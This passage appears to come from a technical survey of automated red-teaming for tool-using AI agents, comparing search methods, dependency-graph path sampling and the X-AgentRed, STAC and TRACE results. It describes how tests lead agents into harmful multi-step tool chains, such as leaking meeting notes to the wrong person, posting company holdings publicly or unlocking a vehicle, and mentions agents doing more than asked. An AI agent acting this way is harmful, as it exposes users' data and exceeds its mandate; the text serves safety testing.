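The embedding score also didn't show a difference between Runs 1 and 3. Both kept 0.63 of their variety by this measure, but at the last update the most common style of request made up 79% of the successful tests in Run 1 and 32% in Run 3. Tava didn't run a comparison with a different reward or a fixed target, so the experiment can't show that rewarding only success caused the narrowing.

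### Making old successes stop paying

Even methods designed to produce varied tests can settle on a few kinds of harm. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. One gives a bonus to tests whose embeddings differ from earlier ones. The other, GFlowNet, tries to sample tests in proportion to their reward instead of looking only for the best. Both produced fairly varied embeddings, but the tests covered few categories of harm. In one set of examples, all three GFlowNet requests were about the same invasion of privacy.

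The researchers therefore also measured categorical distance, the share of pairs of tests that belong to different categories of harm. If 90 of 100 tests are about privacy and 10 are about hate, about 18% of the pairs differ in category, however varied the wording is.

Active Attacks changes the target model during the search. At regular intervals, it trains the target to refuse the tests found so far, so the generator no longer earns much reward for them. It then restarts the generator from its original weights. The variety of tests increased with each round and leveled off after about five. The extra training added about 6% to the running time.

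The researchers trained one copy of a target model on GFlowNet's tests and another on tests from Active Attacks to see whether the new tests exposed different failures. The first copy still failed on 31.28% of the Active Attacks tests, while the second failed on 0.07% of GFlowNet's. GFlowNet's narrower search therefore missed many failures that Active Attacks found, at least for small chatbots.

Tava also retrained the target repeatedly, but the tests still narrowed. This may be because Tava kept training the same generator, whereas Yun and colleagues restarted theirs. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

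A tester who can reach an agent only through an API usually can't retrain it in this way. Even if the tester can, the retrained agent differs from the one the developer plans to release, so the tester would have to confirm each new failure on the original. A simpler option is to stop rewarding failures that the search has already found.

### Rewarding novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a bonus to the generator's reward for tests that differ from its earlier ones. The bonus shrinks as a test becomes familiar. The method measures novelty by comparing the text of the tests.

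Text similarity is a poor measure of whether two tests test the same thing. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that it can miss meaningful differences in risk type and request style. The problem is probably worse for agents, because an agent can make the same tool calls for differently worded requests and use different services for nearly identical ones.

A tester can instead define novelty by what the agent does. *VeriGrey* looks for hidden instructions that cause an agent to do something harmful. When a test fails to cause harm but produces a new sequence of tool calls, the method keeps it for further rewriting. It rewrites a test more often if the agent called a new tool, made a new transition from one tool to the next, or followed a new sequence.

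This feedback, which rewards unusual behavior, also helped the search find failures. With GPT-4.1 as both generator and target, the tests achieved 70.7% of the harmful goals with the feedback and 59.6% without it. On the hardest goals, which often take many steps, the figures were 43.3% and 21.6%. But the study doesn't report how many tools or pairs of tools the tests covered. Because the log includes inputs, reading a different file with the same tool can also count as new behavior.

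### Keeping the best test of each kind

A search that ranks all its tests by one harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same family of attacks (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026). Quality-diversity search avoids this by dividing the tests into groups and keeping the best in each. In MAP-Elites, its best-known form, the groups are the cells of a grid, and each cell holds at most one test (*DEI*, 2026), so a weak test can survive if its cell has nothing better.

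*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this idea to chatbot prompts, using features such as the type of risk and the style of the request. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the search as picking a stored prompt and a cell to fill, then having a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that cell. The search then tries the new prompt on the target and keeps it if it beats the cell's current prompt.

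The tester has to choose the grid's features in advance, and nothing makes the search vary anything else. In the earlier example of an agent with six tools, a tester might use a grid of eight risk types and eight writing styles. All 64 cells could contain a test in which the agent looks up a contact and then sends an email. The grid would be full, but the tests would have used only two of the six tools and one of the 15 possible pairs. *T-MAP* (2026), a study that applies this kind of search to agents, warns that a full grid can hide such repetition.

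The tester could instead use pairs of services as cells. There are 435 possible pairs of 30 services, and splitting each pair by eight risk types would make 3,480 cells, of which 250 tests could fill at most 7%. The tester would also need to assign each test to a cell based on its executed path.

In *OpenART Arena* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues group attacks by features such as which part of the agent's environment each attack changes, rather than by risk and style. Removing the stored attacks lowered the success rate by 3.9 percentage points, from 94.7%. This supports keeping varied attacks for reuse, but it doesn't show that they covered more combinations of tools.

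### Recording which tool calls work together

The search in *T-MAP* uses a grid of eight risk types and eight styles, and keeps a record of how the agent moves from one tool to the next. For each transition, the record contains the number of successes and failures and the reasons for them. The generator uses the record when rewriting a test, so it can avoid transitions that have often failed. Another model compares a successful stored test with the current test in the chosen cell and suggests what to change. After each run, the search adds the new transitions to the record.

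The researchers compared this method with four simpler ones on agents with a single MCP server, such as Gmail or Slack. They also built three agents with two or three servers each. Most methods generated 300 tests per agent. Unlike the billing case, these tests are requests for the agent to do something harmful.

| Method | Distinct successful paths per single-server agent | Distinct paths that crossed servers |
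|---|---|---|
| One test per cell | 1.2 | 14% |
| Repeated independent tests | 6.0 | 21% |
| Refining each test separately | 9.2 | 23% |
| Grid search without the record | 12.8 | 16% |
| *T-MAP* | 21.8 | 46% |

The first column partly reflects how often each method succeeds, because a method with more successes has more chances to find different paths. The second column is more relevant to unfamiliar combinations of services. The ordinary grid search crossed servers less often than repeated independent tests did, which suggests that varying risk and style does little to produce tests that combine services.

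The full method crossed servers about twice as often as the best alternative, but the researchers had already chosen which servers to combine. The three agents allow only five pairs of servers, including Slack with a code runner and a web browser with a file system. A high share of crossing paths could also come from reusing the same few connections.

The researchers credit the transition record in particular for the higher share, but they don't report what the share would be without it. When they removed the record, the number of distinct successful paths per agent fell from 23.88 to 21.38. Removing the comparison between tests had a similar effect, lowering the number to 21.13. The record seems to help, but it explains only a small part of the method's lead.

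Those averages probably cover all eight agents, although the study describes them as averages over the five single-server agents. An average of eight whole numbers can end in .88 or .38, but an average of five can't. Even if the averages do include the three multi-server agents, they don't show how much the record helped the search cross between servers.

### New combinations or familiar ones

A search can use a record of past transitions to avoid calls that rarely work, which leaves more of the budget for other tests. The generator can also use the record to join familiar transitions into new paths.

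In the six-tool example, no run combined the drive with the calendar. Suppose the record shows that the agent can read a file and then send an email, send an email and then list events, and list events and then create one. The generator could join these transitions into a path that reads a file, sends an email, lists events, and creates an event. Every transition is familiar, but the path combines the drive and the calendar for the first time. This path could expose the harm if the harm depends on information from the file ending up in the calendar event.

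The record can also make the search more repetitive. At first, it contains only the transitions that the generator's initial tests produced, so it shares their bias. A generator that favors transitions with high success rates will then use the familiar ones more often, and each success will make it favor them more. A transition may also appear unusable because one early test gave it the wrong input. The recorded reasons for failure can help the generator detect this, but only if it tries the transition again.

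The record's effect depends largely on how the generator uses it. PromptFuzz, the fuzzing method described earlier, keeps similar counts but prioritizes functions it has rarely tried. A tester could do the same with tool transitions, for example by reserving some of the budget for those with few or no attempts.

The published results can't show which effect is stronger, because they include the number of distinct paths but not the number of new transitions. To find out, a tester could run the search with and without the record and count the new transitions and new pairs of services in each round. If the record mainly reinforces familiar combinations, the search that uses it should run out of new ones sooner.

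Transitions that no test has produced are missing from the record. A graph built from the tools' descriptions before any test runs, like the one Jung and colleagues use, can include them.

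## Choosing tool paths from a dependency graph

A tester can also use ordinary software, rather than the generator, to choose the tools. The software picks a path from a dependency graph, in which each point is a tool and an arrow runs from one tool to another when the first tool's output can supply an input the second needs. The generator then writes a scenario around that path. But a language model usually helps to draw the arrows, so its biases can still affect which paths get tested.

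### Drawing the arrows

Jung and colleagues first have Claude Opus 4.8 read each tool's description and list its preconditions, effects and possible harms. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings. Its effect is to give the recipient access, and the possible harm is that sensitive information reaches the wrong person. The harms fall into ten categories, including data loss, economic harm and unauthorized access.

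The model then judges which effects can meet which preconditions. Creating a document gives a sharing tool something to share, but reading a document doesn't give the agent permission to change who can open it. The rule for drawing an arrow is

i → j if at least one effect of tool i can meet at least one precondition of tool j

Each judgment involves only two tools, so it should be easier than inventing a chain of 12. In *In-N-Out*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) measured how much a graph helps a model choose sets of tools where each tool supplies an input to the next. They tested GPT-4o mini on tools from simulated apps. For sets of three, 41.2% of the answers were correct when the model had only the documentation, 71.8% when it also had a graph drawn by another model, and 81.2% when it had one drawn by experts. For sets of five, the figures were 5.6%, 22.8% and 30.6%. A current generator would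 probably need less help than GPT-4o mini, which is small and old.

The agent with six tools in three services can serve as an example again:

| Tool | Service | Needs | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact (A) | Mail | A person's name | An email address |
| Send an email (B) | Mail | An address and some text | A sent message |
| Read a file (C) | Drive | A file's location | Some text |
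| Share a file (D) | Drive | A file's location and an address | Access for that person |
| List events (E) | Calendar | A date | Guests' names and the locations of attached files |
| Create an event (F) | Calendar | A time and an address | An invitation |

Listing events (E) supplies names to A and file locations to C and D. Looking up a contact (A) supplies addresses to B, D and F, and reading a file (C) supplies text to B. The graph therefore has seven of the 30 possible arrows: EA, EC, ED, AB, AD, AF and CB. Three tools, B, D and F, can leak information.

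### Walking backward from a harm

To choose a path, the software picks a type of harm and a tool that could cause it. It then walks backward through the graph, repeatedly choosing at random a tool with an arrow into the current one, until the path reaches a set length. It reverses this path so that the potentially harmful tool comes last. Jung and colleagues spread the starting points of the backward walks evenly over the types of harm.

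Suppose the walk starts from sharing a file (D). Arrows lead into D from A and E, and the software happens to choose A. The only arrow into A comes from E, so the path is EAD: list events, look up a contact, share a file. This path combines the calendar with the drive, which none of the ten runs in the earlier example did.

To write a scenario for this path, the model first picks one of 12 factors that could make the path go wrong, such as tool misuse or a failure of human oversight. It then writes an ordinary user request and a starting state. In this case, the user might ask the agent to share the notes from Tuesday's budget meeting with Anna, who was there. The address book contains two Annas, a colleague who attended and a client who didn't. The agent can complete the task safely by checking the guest list or asking the user. If it takes the first match, it may give the client the company's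 budget.

If the target runs the scenario without causing harm, the tester's model plays the user and sends follow-up messages based on the target's replies, up to a limit.

### Substituting and repairing steps

Jung and colleagues generate 50 scenarios at a time. Up to a quarter are variations on paths that caused harm, up to a quarter are repaired versions of paths that got stuck, and the rest come from new random walks.

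To vary a harmful path, the model keeps the steps that caused the harm and replaces others with neighboring tools in the graph. If the example agent gained a chat service whose search tool returned names and attached files, that tool could replace the calendar step. In one case from the study, an agent looked up a meeting note in Notion, then located and unlocked a company vehicle. The variation was a new path that used a different Notion lookup, but it exposed the same mistake when the agent unlocked an unattended vehicle in a public garage.

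Repairs are necessary because an arrow requires only one precondition to be met. The walk could produce the path ECB, which lists events, reads an attached file and sends an email. The file supplies text for the email, but no step supplies the address. If the agent gets stuck, the model records the missing precondition, updates the arrows and adds a contact lookup before the email. In another case from the study, a task about a company's funds stopped because a Notion query lacked an authenticated data source. The repair added four steps, and the agent then posted the company's holdings in a channel with 214 members.

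*EnvFactory* (2026), a system that creates training tasks for agents, avoids many such gaps by requiring, when it first chooses the tools, that every input come from the user or an earlier tool. It also lets a path branch, because a plain random walk produces a single line of tools even when one tool needs results from two others. The restriction to a single line also matters for leaks like the billing case, where one message combines results from several separate lookups.

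### The same idea in web service testing

Testers of web services used dependencies between requests years before agents became common. Programs communicate with these services through a REST API, a set of requests such as creating or deleting a blog post. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) introduced a testing tool that reads an API's specification and finds which requests return something that others need. Deleting a post, for example, requires the ID number that the service returned when it created the post. The tool builds sequences one request at a time. It adds a request only if earlier ones supply every object that the new request needs, and it drops sequences that the service rejects.

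The researchers tested this method by planting a bug in a small blog service. The bug appeared only when a request to update a post included a checksum, a code calculated from the post's text, that an earlier request had returned. Using sequences of up to three requests, the tool never found the bug when it ignored dependencies. When it used dependencies, it needed over 4,600 tests if it ignored the service's refusals and fewer than 800 if it learned from them. Using dependencies can therefore be essential to finding a bug, although the researchers designed this one to require it.

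Finding the dependencies is still difficult. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) reports that the simple rules in REST-ler and a similar tool are inaccurate, so they can miss some dependencies and infer false ones. According to *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026), API developers can now declare dependencies in the specification, so testers don't have to guess them. *AutoRestTest at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (2026) describes a tool that compares the meanings of input and output names, then updates its graph when testing reveals new dependencies.

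REST-ler can send its requests directly and recognize a bug by the service's error code. Testers of agents have neither advantage.

### Finding chains in source code

A tester who has the tools' source code can rely less on a model's judgment. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu and colleagues look for tools that perform high-risk operations, such as running a command or querying a database. They keep a tool only if its inputs can affect that operation, which leaves 199 of the 998 tools in their 20 agents.

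They then work backward from these tools using two rules. The first connects two tools when the output of one, or a field in that output, matches an input of the other. The second connects a tool that saves data to a tool that can later read or run it. These rules produce too many chains because many tools accept any text. For example, a document summary could technically go into a tool that creates a database index, although no sensible task would require it. A language model removes such chains, leaving 2,388.

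The researchers checked ten chains from each agent. Of the 740 arrows in these chains, 714 (96.49%) were correct, and 183 of the 200 chains (91.5%) contained no false arrow. These figures measure precision, the share of reported connections that are real. The researchers didn't measure recall, the share of real connections that the method finds.

The full system found 365 confirmed security flaws, 302 of which required more than one tool. Without chain extraction, it found 63, the same as the number of single-tool flaws the full system found.

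Wu and colleagues also had to make the agents follow the chains. They wrote a step-by-step request for each chain and revised it when the agent's calls departed from the chain. In a sample of 200 chains, the revisions raised the share of runs that followed the chain from 27.05% to 95.45%. Such detailed requests can show that a path is dangerous, but not that an agent would choose it when given an ordinary request.

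A tester can list every path in the graph if there are few enough tools. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for four agents with 23 to 36 tools each. They matched data types, had a model check the matches, and listed every path without loops from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out. The agents sent out more data than the task required on 347 of the 608 paths.

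Testers can't list every path through the 914 tools in Jung and colleagues' study. The graph has 29,367 arrows, or about 32 leading out of each tool. If every tool had exactly 32, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ paths of 12 tools. The graph rules out nearly all of the 3 × 10³⁵ sequences of 12 different tools, but testers still have to sample from the paths that remain.

### Why covering arrays don't solve the problem

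Covering arrays seem at first to make sampling unnecessary. Treat each tool as a switch that is on or off in each test. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the known formula for the smallest number of tests that covers all four on-off combinations for every pair of switches. N tests are enough for k switches if

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Thirteen tests can cover all the pairs among up to 792 switches, and 14 can do so for up to 1,716, so 14 tests would be enough for 914 tools.

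The number of tests is so low because the tests use so many tools at once. With four tools, five tests are enough: one that uses all four, and four that use one tool each. Only the first test uses any two tools together. In a balanced array for 914 tools, each tool is on in half of the 14 tests, so the average test uses 457 tools. No ordinary request would make an agent use that many. If a request did and the agent caused harm, the tester would have 104,196 pairs of tools to investigate.

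Testers can forbid particular combinations, and Serra and colleagues study arrays with such restrictions. But a forbidden pair rules out only one combination of two switches, while a realistic agent test needs a limit on the total number of tools. If each test can include at most 12 tools, it contains at most 66 unordered pairs, so covering all 417,241 possible pairs takes at least 6,322 tests, compared with 14 without the limit.

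A dependency graph makes the task smaller but doesn't bring it within the usual budget. A path of 12 tools crosses 11 arrows:

| Goal | Total | Most per 12-tool test | Fewest tests needed | Most that 250 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unordered pair of tools | 417,241 | 66 | 6,322 | 4.0% |
| Every arrow in the graph | 29,367 | 11 | 2,670 | 9.4% |

These minimums assume that no test repeats a pair or an arrow. Random sampling would repeat some, so it covers less. If every step were equally likely to cross any arrow, 250 tests would cross about 8.9% of the arrows, and crossing 95% would take about 8,000 tests. Shorter paths also reduce coverage, and with eight tools per path, 250 tests can cross at most 6.0% of the arrows.

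With so few tests, a tester can still spread them evenly over other features. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether coding agents do more than the user asked. They use Latin hypercube sampling to vary five features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files. This method divides each feature's range into equal parts and uses every part equally often. A graph of permitted actions keeps the steps in a workable order, such as listing a folder before deleting a file from it. The sampling balances each feature separately but doesn't guarantee that every combination of feature values appears.

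### How bias can move into the graph

A model that rarely combines two services may also omit the arrow between them from the dependency graph, even when one's output could serve as the other's input. Walks through the graph would then never go directly from one to the other, however many tests the tester ran.

Lee and colleagues found that models can make many mistakes of this kind. Two experienced developers examined 550 tools and decided which outputs could supply which inputs. GPT-4.1 labeled 70.0% of the connections correctly in one collection of tools and 47.7% in the other. Guessing would have been right a third of the time in both. The researchers had removed the easy cases, and newer models are probably more accurate. But Jung and colleagues don't report comparing Opus 4.8's arrows with human judgments.

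The errors also depended on whether a connection crossed between apps or subject areas. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other. In a collection of simulated apps, it missed 46% of the reliable connections between apps and 18% of those within an app. In the other collection, it made the opposite error, labeling 48% of the false pairs within a subject area as reliable, compared with 24% of those between areas. Both errors give the graph too large a share of connections within an app or subject area. The cause may be similar wording rather than familiarity from training, since tools in the same app often use the same names for their inputs and outputs.

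Even a biased graph may contain more unusual tool combinations than people would write. In the developers' graph of the simulated apps, 78% of the connections between outputs and inputs crossed between apps, but only 30% of the tasks supplied with the apps combined tools from different apps. If a model missed 46% of the connections between apps and 18% of those within them, about 70% of the connections it found would still cross between apps. This calculation ignores false connections and assumes that the model would miss weaker connections at the same rates as reliable ones.

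Some methods remove unusual combinations on purpose. Wu and colleagues' model rejects chains that don't look like a realistic task. Lee and colleagues' developers rejected connections that seemed unnatural, such as finding your own email address through a friend search to reset your password. These filters make sense for a collection of normal tasks, but a safety test should look for failures such as an agent using the friend search and resetting someone else's password.

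Graphs based on past use favor familiar combinations even more directly. *ToolSpace* (2026), which creates training tasks, builds its graph from records of real tool use and gives more weight to frequent transitions. Like *T-MAP*'s record, the graph doesn't include transitions that haven't occurred.

### Connections that the graph misses

Jung and colleagues' graph has no arrow for 805,115 of the 834,482 ordered pairs of tools. If just 1% of those omissions were mistakes, the graph would be missing about 8,050 real arrows, more than a fifth of all real arrows. Opus 4.8 probably did not check each pair separately, because generating all the tests, including building the graph, took only about 22,100 model calls.

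In their four smaller agents, Lin and colleagues' method found 301 of 321 real connections between tools, a recall of 93.77%. It tended to miss connections that the tools' descriptions didn't state or that involved unusual data formats. The researchers had used a model to help choose tools that covered common needs, so recall could be lower for unfamiliar services.

A small check of the removed pairs can't rule out that many realistic connections were lost. Lee and colleagues inspected 100 of the pairs that their filters had removed from the collection of simulated apps, and found no realistic connections. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the removed pairs could be realistic. That would be about 56,000 connections, more than the 32,854 that the developers identified.

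Other tools may have no arrows. *ParaAgent* (2026), a study on training agents, built a graph of 50,011 tools. Simple filters narrowed the set of tool pairs, and several language models then voted on the remaining pairs. The graph contains 147,503 arrows, but 16,991 tools, about a third, have none. A random walk can reach such a tool only by starting there, and the resulting path contains no other tools.

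A graph can also omit a connection because the later tool doesn't require the data. In the six-tool example, no arrow leads from reading a file (C) to creating an event (F), since an event requires only a time and an address. But an agent could copy private text from the file into the event's description, where every guest would see it. To include this path, the tester would have to draw arrows for optional inputs as well as required ones.

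Running the tools can reveal some false arrows. *GOAT* (2025), a method for training agents, starts with too many arrows, removes the clearly incompatible ones and calls tools to check whether their outputs fit the next tool's inputs. *ToolVerse* (2026) removes dependencies that can't be executed, along with those that form loops. These checks can't restore a connection that an earlier step left out, and they are less informative in a simulation. In Jung and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 both drew the arrows and wrote the tools' replies, so a connection that would fail with real tools could work in the test.

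To find out whether familiarity affects the graph, a tester could give well-known services invented names, keep their descriptions otherwise the same, and have the model draw the arrows again. If arrows disappeared, the model had based them on training data about those services. That data might be correct, so people would still need to check the arrows that changed.

### Why some tools appear more often

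A random walk has favorites even if every arrow is correct. Suppose the walks in the six-tool example start equally often from B, D and F, choose evenly among the arrows leading into each tool, and stop when there are none:

| Path | Share of walks |
|---|---|
| EAF | 1/3 |
| EAB | 1/6 |
| EAD | 1/6 |
| ECB | 1/6 |
| ED | 1/6 |

Looking up a contact (A) appears in two-thirds of the walks and reading a file (C) in one-sixth, because A supplies three tools and C supplies only one. Every walk includes listing events (E). In Jung and colleagues' tests, the ten most-used tools accounted for 24.3% of tool use, compared with 1.1% if the agents had used all 914 equally. That concentration may be due partly to the shape of the graph and may also reflect the targets' preferences.

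A tester can make the walks more even by favoring seldom-crossed arrows, much as PromptFuzz favors neglected functions. REST-ler's default search goes further and tries to add every request to at least one sequence in each round. Atlidakis and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search and a random walk on a group of GitLab requests. After five hours, the default search had run 1,482 lines of code beyond those that run at startup, compared with 1,486 for the exhaustive search and 1,442 for the random walk. These differences are small, but the exhaustive search reached sequences of only four requests, while the default search reached 17 and the random walk 14.

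### Adding new services

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the graph up to date takes extra computation. When a service adds or changes a tool, the model has to describe the tool and check its possible connections.

Once the graph has its arrows, the tester can concentrate on those added by a new service. If a new service with 20 tools were as well connected as the rest of the graph, about 3.5% of its 36,940 new pairs, or about 1,300, would have arrows. A 12-tool path can include at most 11 arrows, so covering all 1,300 would take at least 119 tests. A budget of 250 tests could therefore be enough to try most of a new service's known connections at least once, although it is far too small for the whole graph.

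## A direct comparison of prompted and graph-based testing

In October 2026, Jung and colleagues compared their graph-based method, X-AgentRed, with STAC and TRACE, two methods in which a model proposes the tests itself. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four targets: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. All the targets worked in the same simulation of 30 services. Claude Opus 4.8 was the generator for all three methods, and two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to agree on any harm.

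### The two prompted methods

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, had a model plan chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. The same model then tried each call in the test environment and repaired the ones that failed. In their own tests, they gave the target the earlier steps as a conversation that had supposedly already taken place, leaving it only the last step to carry out. Across eight older models, an average of 91.2% of the 483 cases succeeded.

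Jung and colleagues instead made their targets carry out every step from the beginning, with up to three follow-up messages from the user, and STAC's rate was 10.5%. They also used different targets and judges and defined success differently. Li and colleagues test a user who secretly wants the harm, while Jung and colleagues count a scenario only if every request is benign. The 10.5% therefore measures STAC adapted to a different task and is weak evidence of how well the original works.

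Jung and colleagues had to change TRACE even more. *TRACE* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) begins with an openly harmful task, splits it into smaller ones and revises those that the target refuses. Jung and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description. Because their tasks already named pairs of tools, every path that TRACE declared had exactly two tools. TRACE also sent no follow-up messages after its search ended.

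### The results by target

| Target | Harmful path rate: X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE | Tool coverage: X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 37.1% | 15.1% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 43.8% | 14.2% | 34.6% |
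| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |

X-AgentRed had the highest harmful path rate and the widest coverage on every target. TRACE covered more tools than STAC but found fewer failures. X-AgentRed also concentrated least on a small set of tools. Its ten most-used tools made up 24.3% of its tool use, compared with 43.2% for STAC and 48.9% for TRACE.

Jung and colleagues report that X-AgentRed's harmful path rate was 1.77 times STAC's and 10.36 times TRACE's. They divided the rates for each target and averaged the four ratios. Dividing the total numbers of harmful scenarios (192 for X-AgentRed, 105 for STAC and 27 for TRACE) gives 1.83 and 7.1. Their figure for TRACE is much higher because TRACE found only one harmful scenario with Claude Opus 4.8, which makes the ratio for that target 19. If TRACE had found two, the average would have been 8.0.

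Each method ran only once per target, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs. A rough estimate that treats the scenarios as independent shows a clear lead for X-AgentRed over STAC on GLM-5.2 (19.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 26) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (8.4 points, 2 to 14). The leads on GPT-5.6 Sol (interval of −1 to 12 points) and Claude Opus 4.8 (−3 to 6) could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 alone accounts for 48 of the 87 additional harmful scenarios.

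The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios aren't independent. X-AgentRed builds some of its scenarios on earlier ones, so a chance success can affect many later tests. STAC used the same 250 scenarios for all four targets, so a weak set would have lowered its results on all of them.

### Coverage per tool use

Much of the difference in coverage could come from the length of the runs. X-AgentRed's runs used 13.1 different tools on average and STAC's used 4.6. Multiplying by 250 gives the number of tool uses, if we count each tool once per run:

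| | X-AgentRed | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Different tools per run | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Tool uses in 250 runs | 3,275 | 1,150 |
| Tools covered, out of 914 | 379 | 127 |
| New tools per use | 0.116 | 0.110 |
| Expected coverage with random choice | 97% | 72% |

The two methods found new tools at nearly the same rate per use. This still favors X-AgentRed somewhat, because nearly every tool is new in the first few runs, while later runs mostly repeat earlier tools. X-AgentRed kept up nearly the same average rate over almost three times as many uses, so its choices must have been more varied.

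Ecologists use rarefaction to compare samples of different sizes. They take random subsets of the larger sample, each as big as the smaller sample, and average the number of species in them. Here, 88 of X-AgentRed's runs contain about as many tool uses as all 250 of STAC's. Because later runs tend to add fewer new tools, those 88 runs, which are 35% of X-AgentRed's total, should cover at least 35% of the tools that all its runs covered. That is 133 tools, compared with STAC's 127. With an equal number of tool uses, X-AgentRed's threefold lead in coverage could therefore shrink to as little as 5%. The true lead is probably larger, and the researchers could calculate it from their logs.

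The last row of the table shows what would happen if every use picked one of the 914 tools at random. After u uses, the expected coverage is

1 − (1 − 1/914)^u

X-AgentRed reached 43% of this figure and STAC reached 19%, so both concentrated on some tools far more than random choice would. But most random combinations are meaningless, so a tester wouldn't aim to match random choice.

The top-ten shares also depend on the length of the runs. X-AgentRed's ten most-used tools account for about 800 of its 3,275 tool uses, so each appeared in about 80 of the 250 runs on average. STAC's ten account for about 500 of 1,150, or 50 runs each. X-AgentRed's top ten therefore appeared in more of its runs than STAC's did, and their share of use was lower only because each run also contained many other tools.

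Part of the difference in chain length comes from the methods' settings. Li and colleagues limited their chains to six calls, while X-AgentRed's successful paths had up to 12 planned steps. Follow-up messages also add calls, and a run gets more of these messages if it hasn't yet caused harm. A tester could separate the effect of the graph from that of length by asking Claude Opus 4.8 for chains of the same length without a graph.

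TRACE's coverage is harder to interpret because it includes tools that the target called during repeated search attempts. TRACE declared nearly the same number of paths for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 (248 and 246), and the top ten tools had a 48% share of each set. Yet it covered 34.6% of the tools on GLM-5.2 and only 19.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. The targets' behavior during the search probably explains much of that gap.

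Jung and colleagues don't report pair coverage, which would show more directly whether the tests tried new combinations. A run with 13.1 tools contains about 79 unordered pairs, so 250 such runs could cover at most about 4.7% of the 417,241 possible pairs. STAC's shorter runs could cover at most about 0.5%. Runs of uneven length would raise both limits somewhat, and repeated pairs would lower the actual coverage.

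### Follow-up messages and feedback

The judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of X-AgentRed's scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the whole conversation. So in roughly 181 of the 192 harmful scenarios, the evidence appeared only after Claude Opus 4.8, which played the user, had read the agent's replies and written at least one more message.

The follow-up messages may therefore matter as much as the path. They could steer the agent toward the harm, or the agent may need several turns to complete a long task. The judges read the complete conversations, so the 1.1% doesn't show what would have happened if the user had stopped after the first message. STAC also used follow-up messages, but Jung and colleagues give no opening-turn figure for it. A tester could rerun both sets of scenarios with only the first message, or with a fixed set of neutral replies.

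Feedback from earlier scenarios seems to explain less of X-AgentRed's lead. The harmful path rate was 18.0% for new random walks, 27.7% for variations on harmful paths, and 15.5% for repaired paths. The variations had an advantage because each began with a path that had already caused harm.

X-AgentRed ran five rounds of 50 scenarios per target. In the first round, when it had no feedback to use, its harmful path rate was 16.5%, still above STAC's 10.5%. The averages for the next four rounds were 24.0%, 16.0%, 19.0% and 20.5%, with no steady improvement. X-AgentRed did best against Claude Opus 4.8 in the first round.

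X-AgentRed also needed fewer model calls to write each scenario (22) than STAC (55) or TRACE (103). These figures exclude the calls for running the target, simulating the services, writing follow-up messages and judging the results. Including them could change the ranking, because the simulator has to respond to every tool call, and X-AgentRed's runs averaged 23.2 tool calls, compared with 7.8 for STAC.

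### The effect of the judges

The harmful path rate depends heavily on whether one judge is enough. These are the rates for X-AgentRed's scenarios:

| Target | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Either judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 50.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 33.2% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 60.8% | 31.6% |

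If one judge were enough to count a scenario as harmful, the average would be 43.1% instead of 19.2%. When at least one judge found a scenario harmful, both did in only 27% to 54% of cases, depending on the target. Requiring agreement is more cautious, but it doesn't make the judges accurate. The researchers read all 192 harmful records themselves and found no sign that the method had exploited the scoring, but that check can't reveal harm that one or both judges missed.

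The judges may also have been lenient toward models from their own developer. Claude Opus 5 found about 1.3 times as many harmful scenarios as GPT-5.6 Sol when the targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which come from other companies. It found almost twice as many when the target was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and fewer when the target was Claude Opus 4.8. Four targets are too few to establish a bias, but if there is one, requiring both judges to agree makes the Claude and GPT targets look safer than they are.

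The same judges assessed all three methods, so strict judging alone doesn't explain X-AgentRed's lead. But Jung and colleagues give the alternative rates only for X-AgentRed. If the judges disagreed more often about STAC's scenarios, accepting either judge's verdict would narrow the gap.

### Limits on the tools DeepSeek could see

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interface accepts at most 256 tools. For each scenario, the researchers included the tools it required and filled the remaining places in a fixed order. Many tools were therefore available only in scenarios that required them, which gave an advantage to the method with longer plans. The effect on the overall comparison was probably small, because X-AgentRed's coverage was 3.0 times STAC's on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and between 2.5 and 3.4 times on the other three targets.

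### How many harmful paths remain

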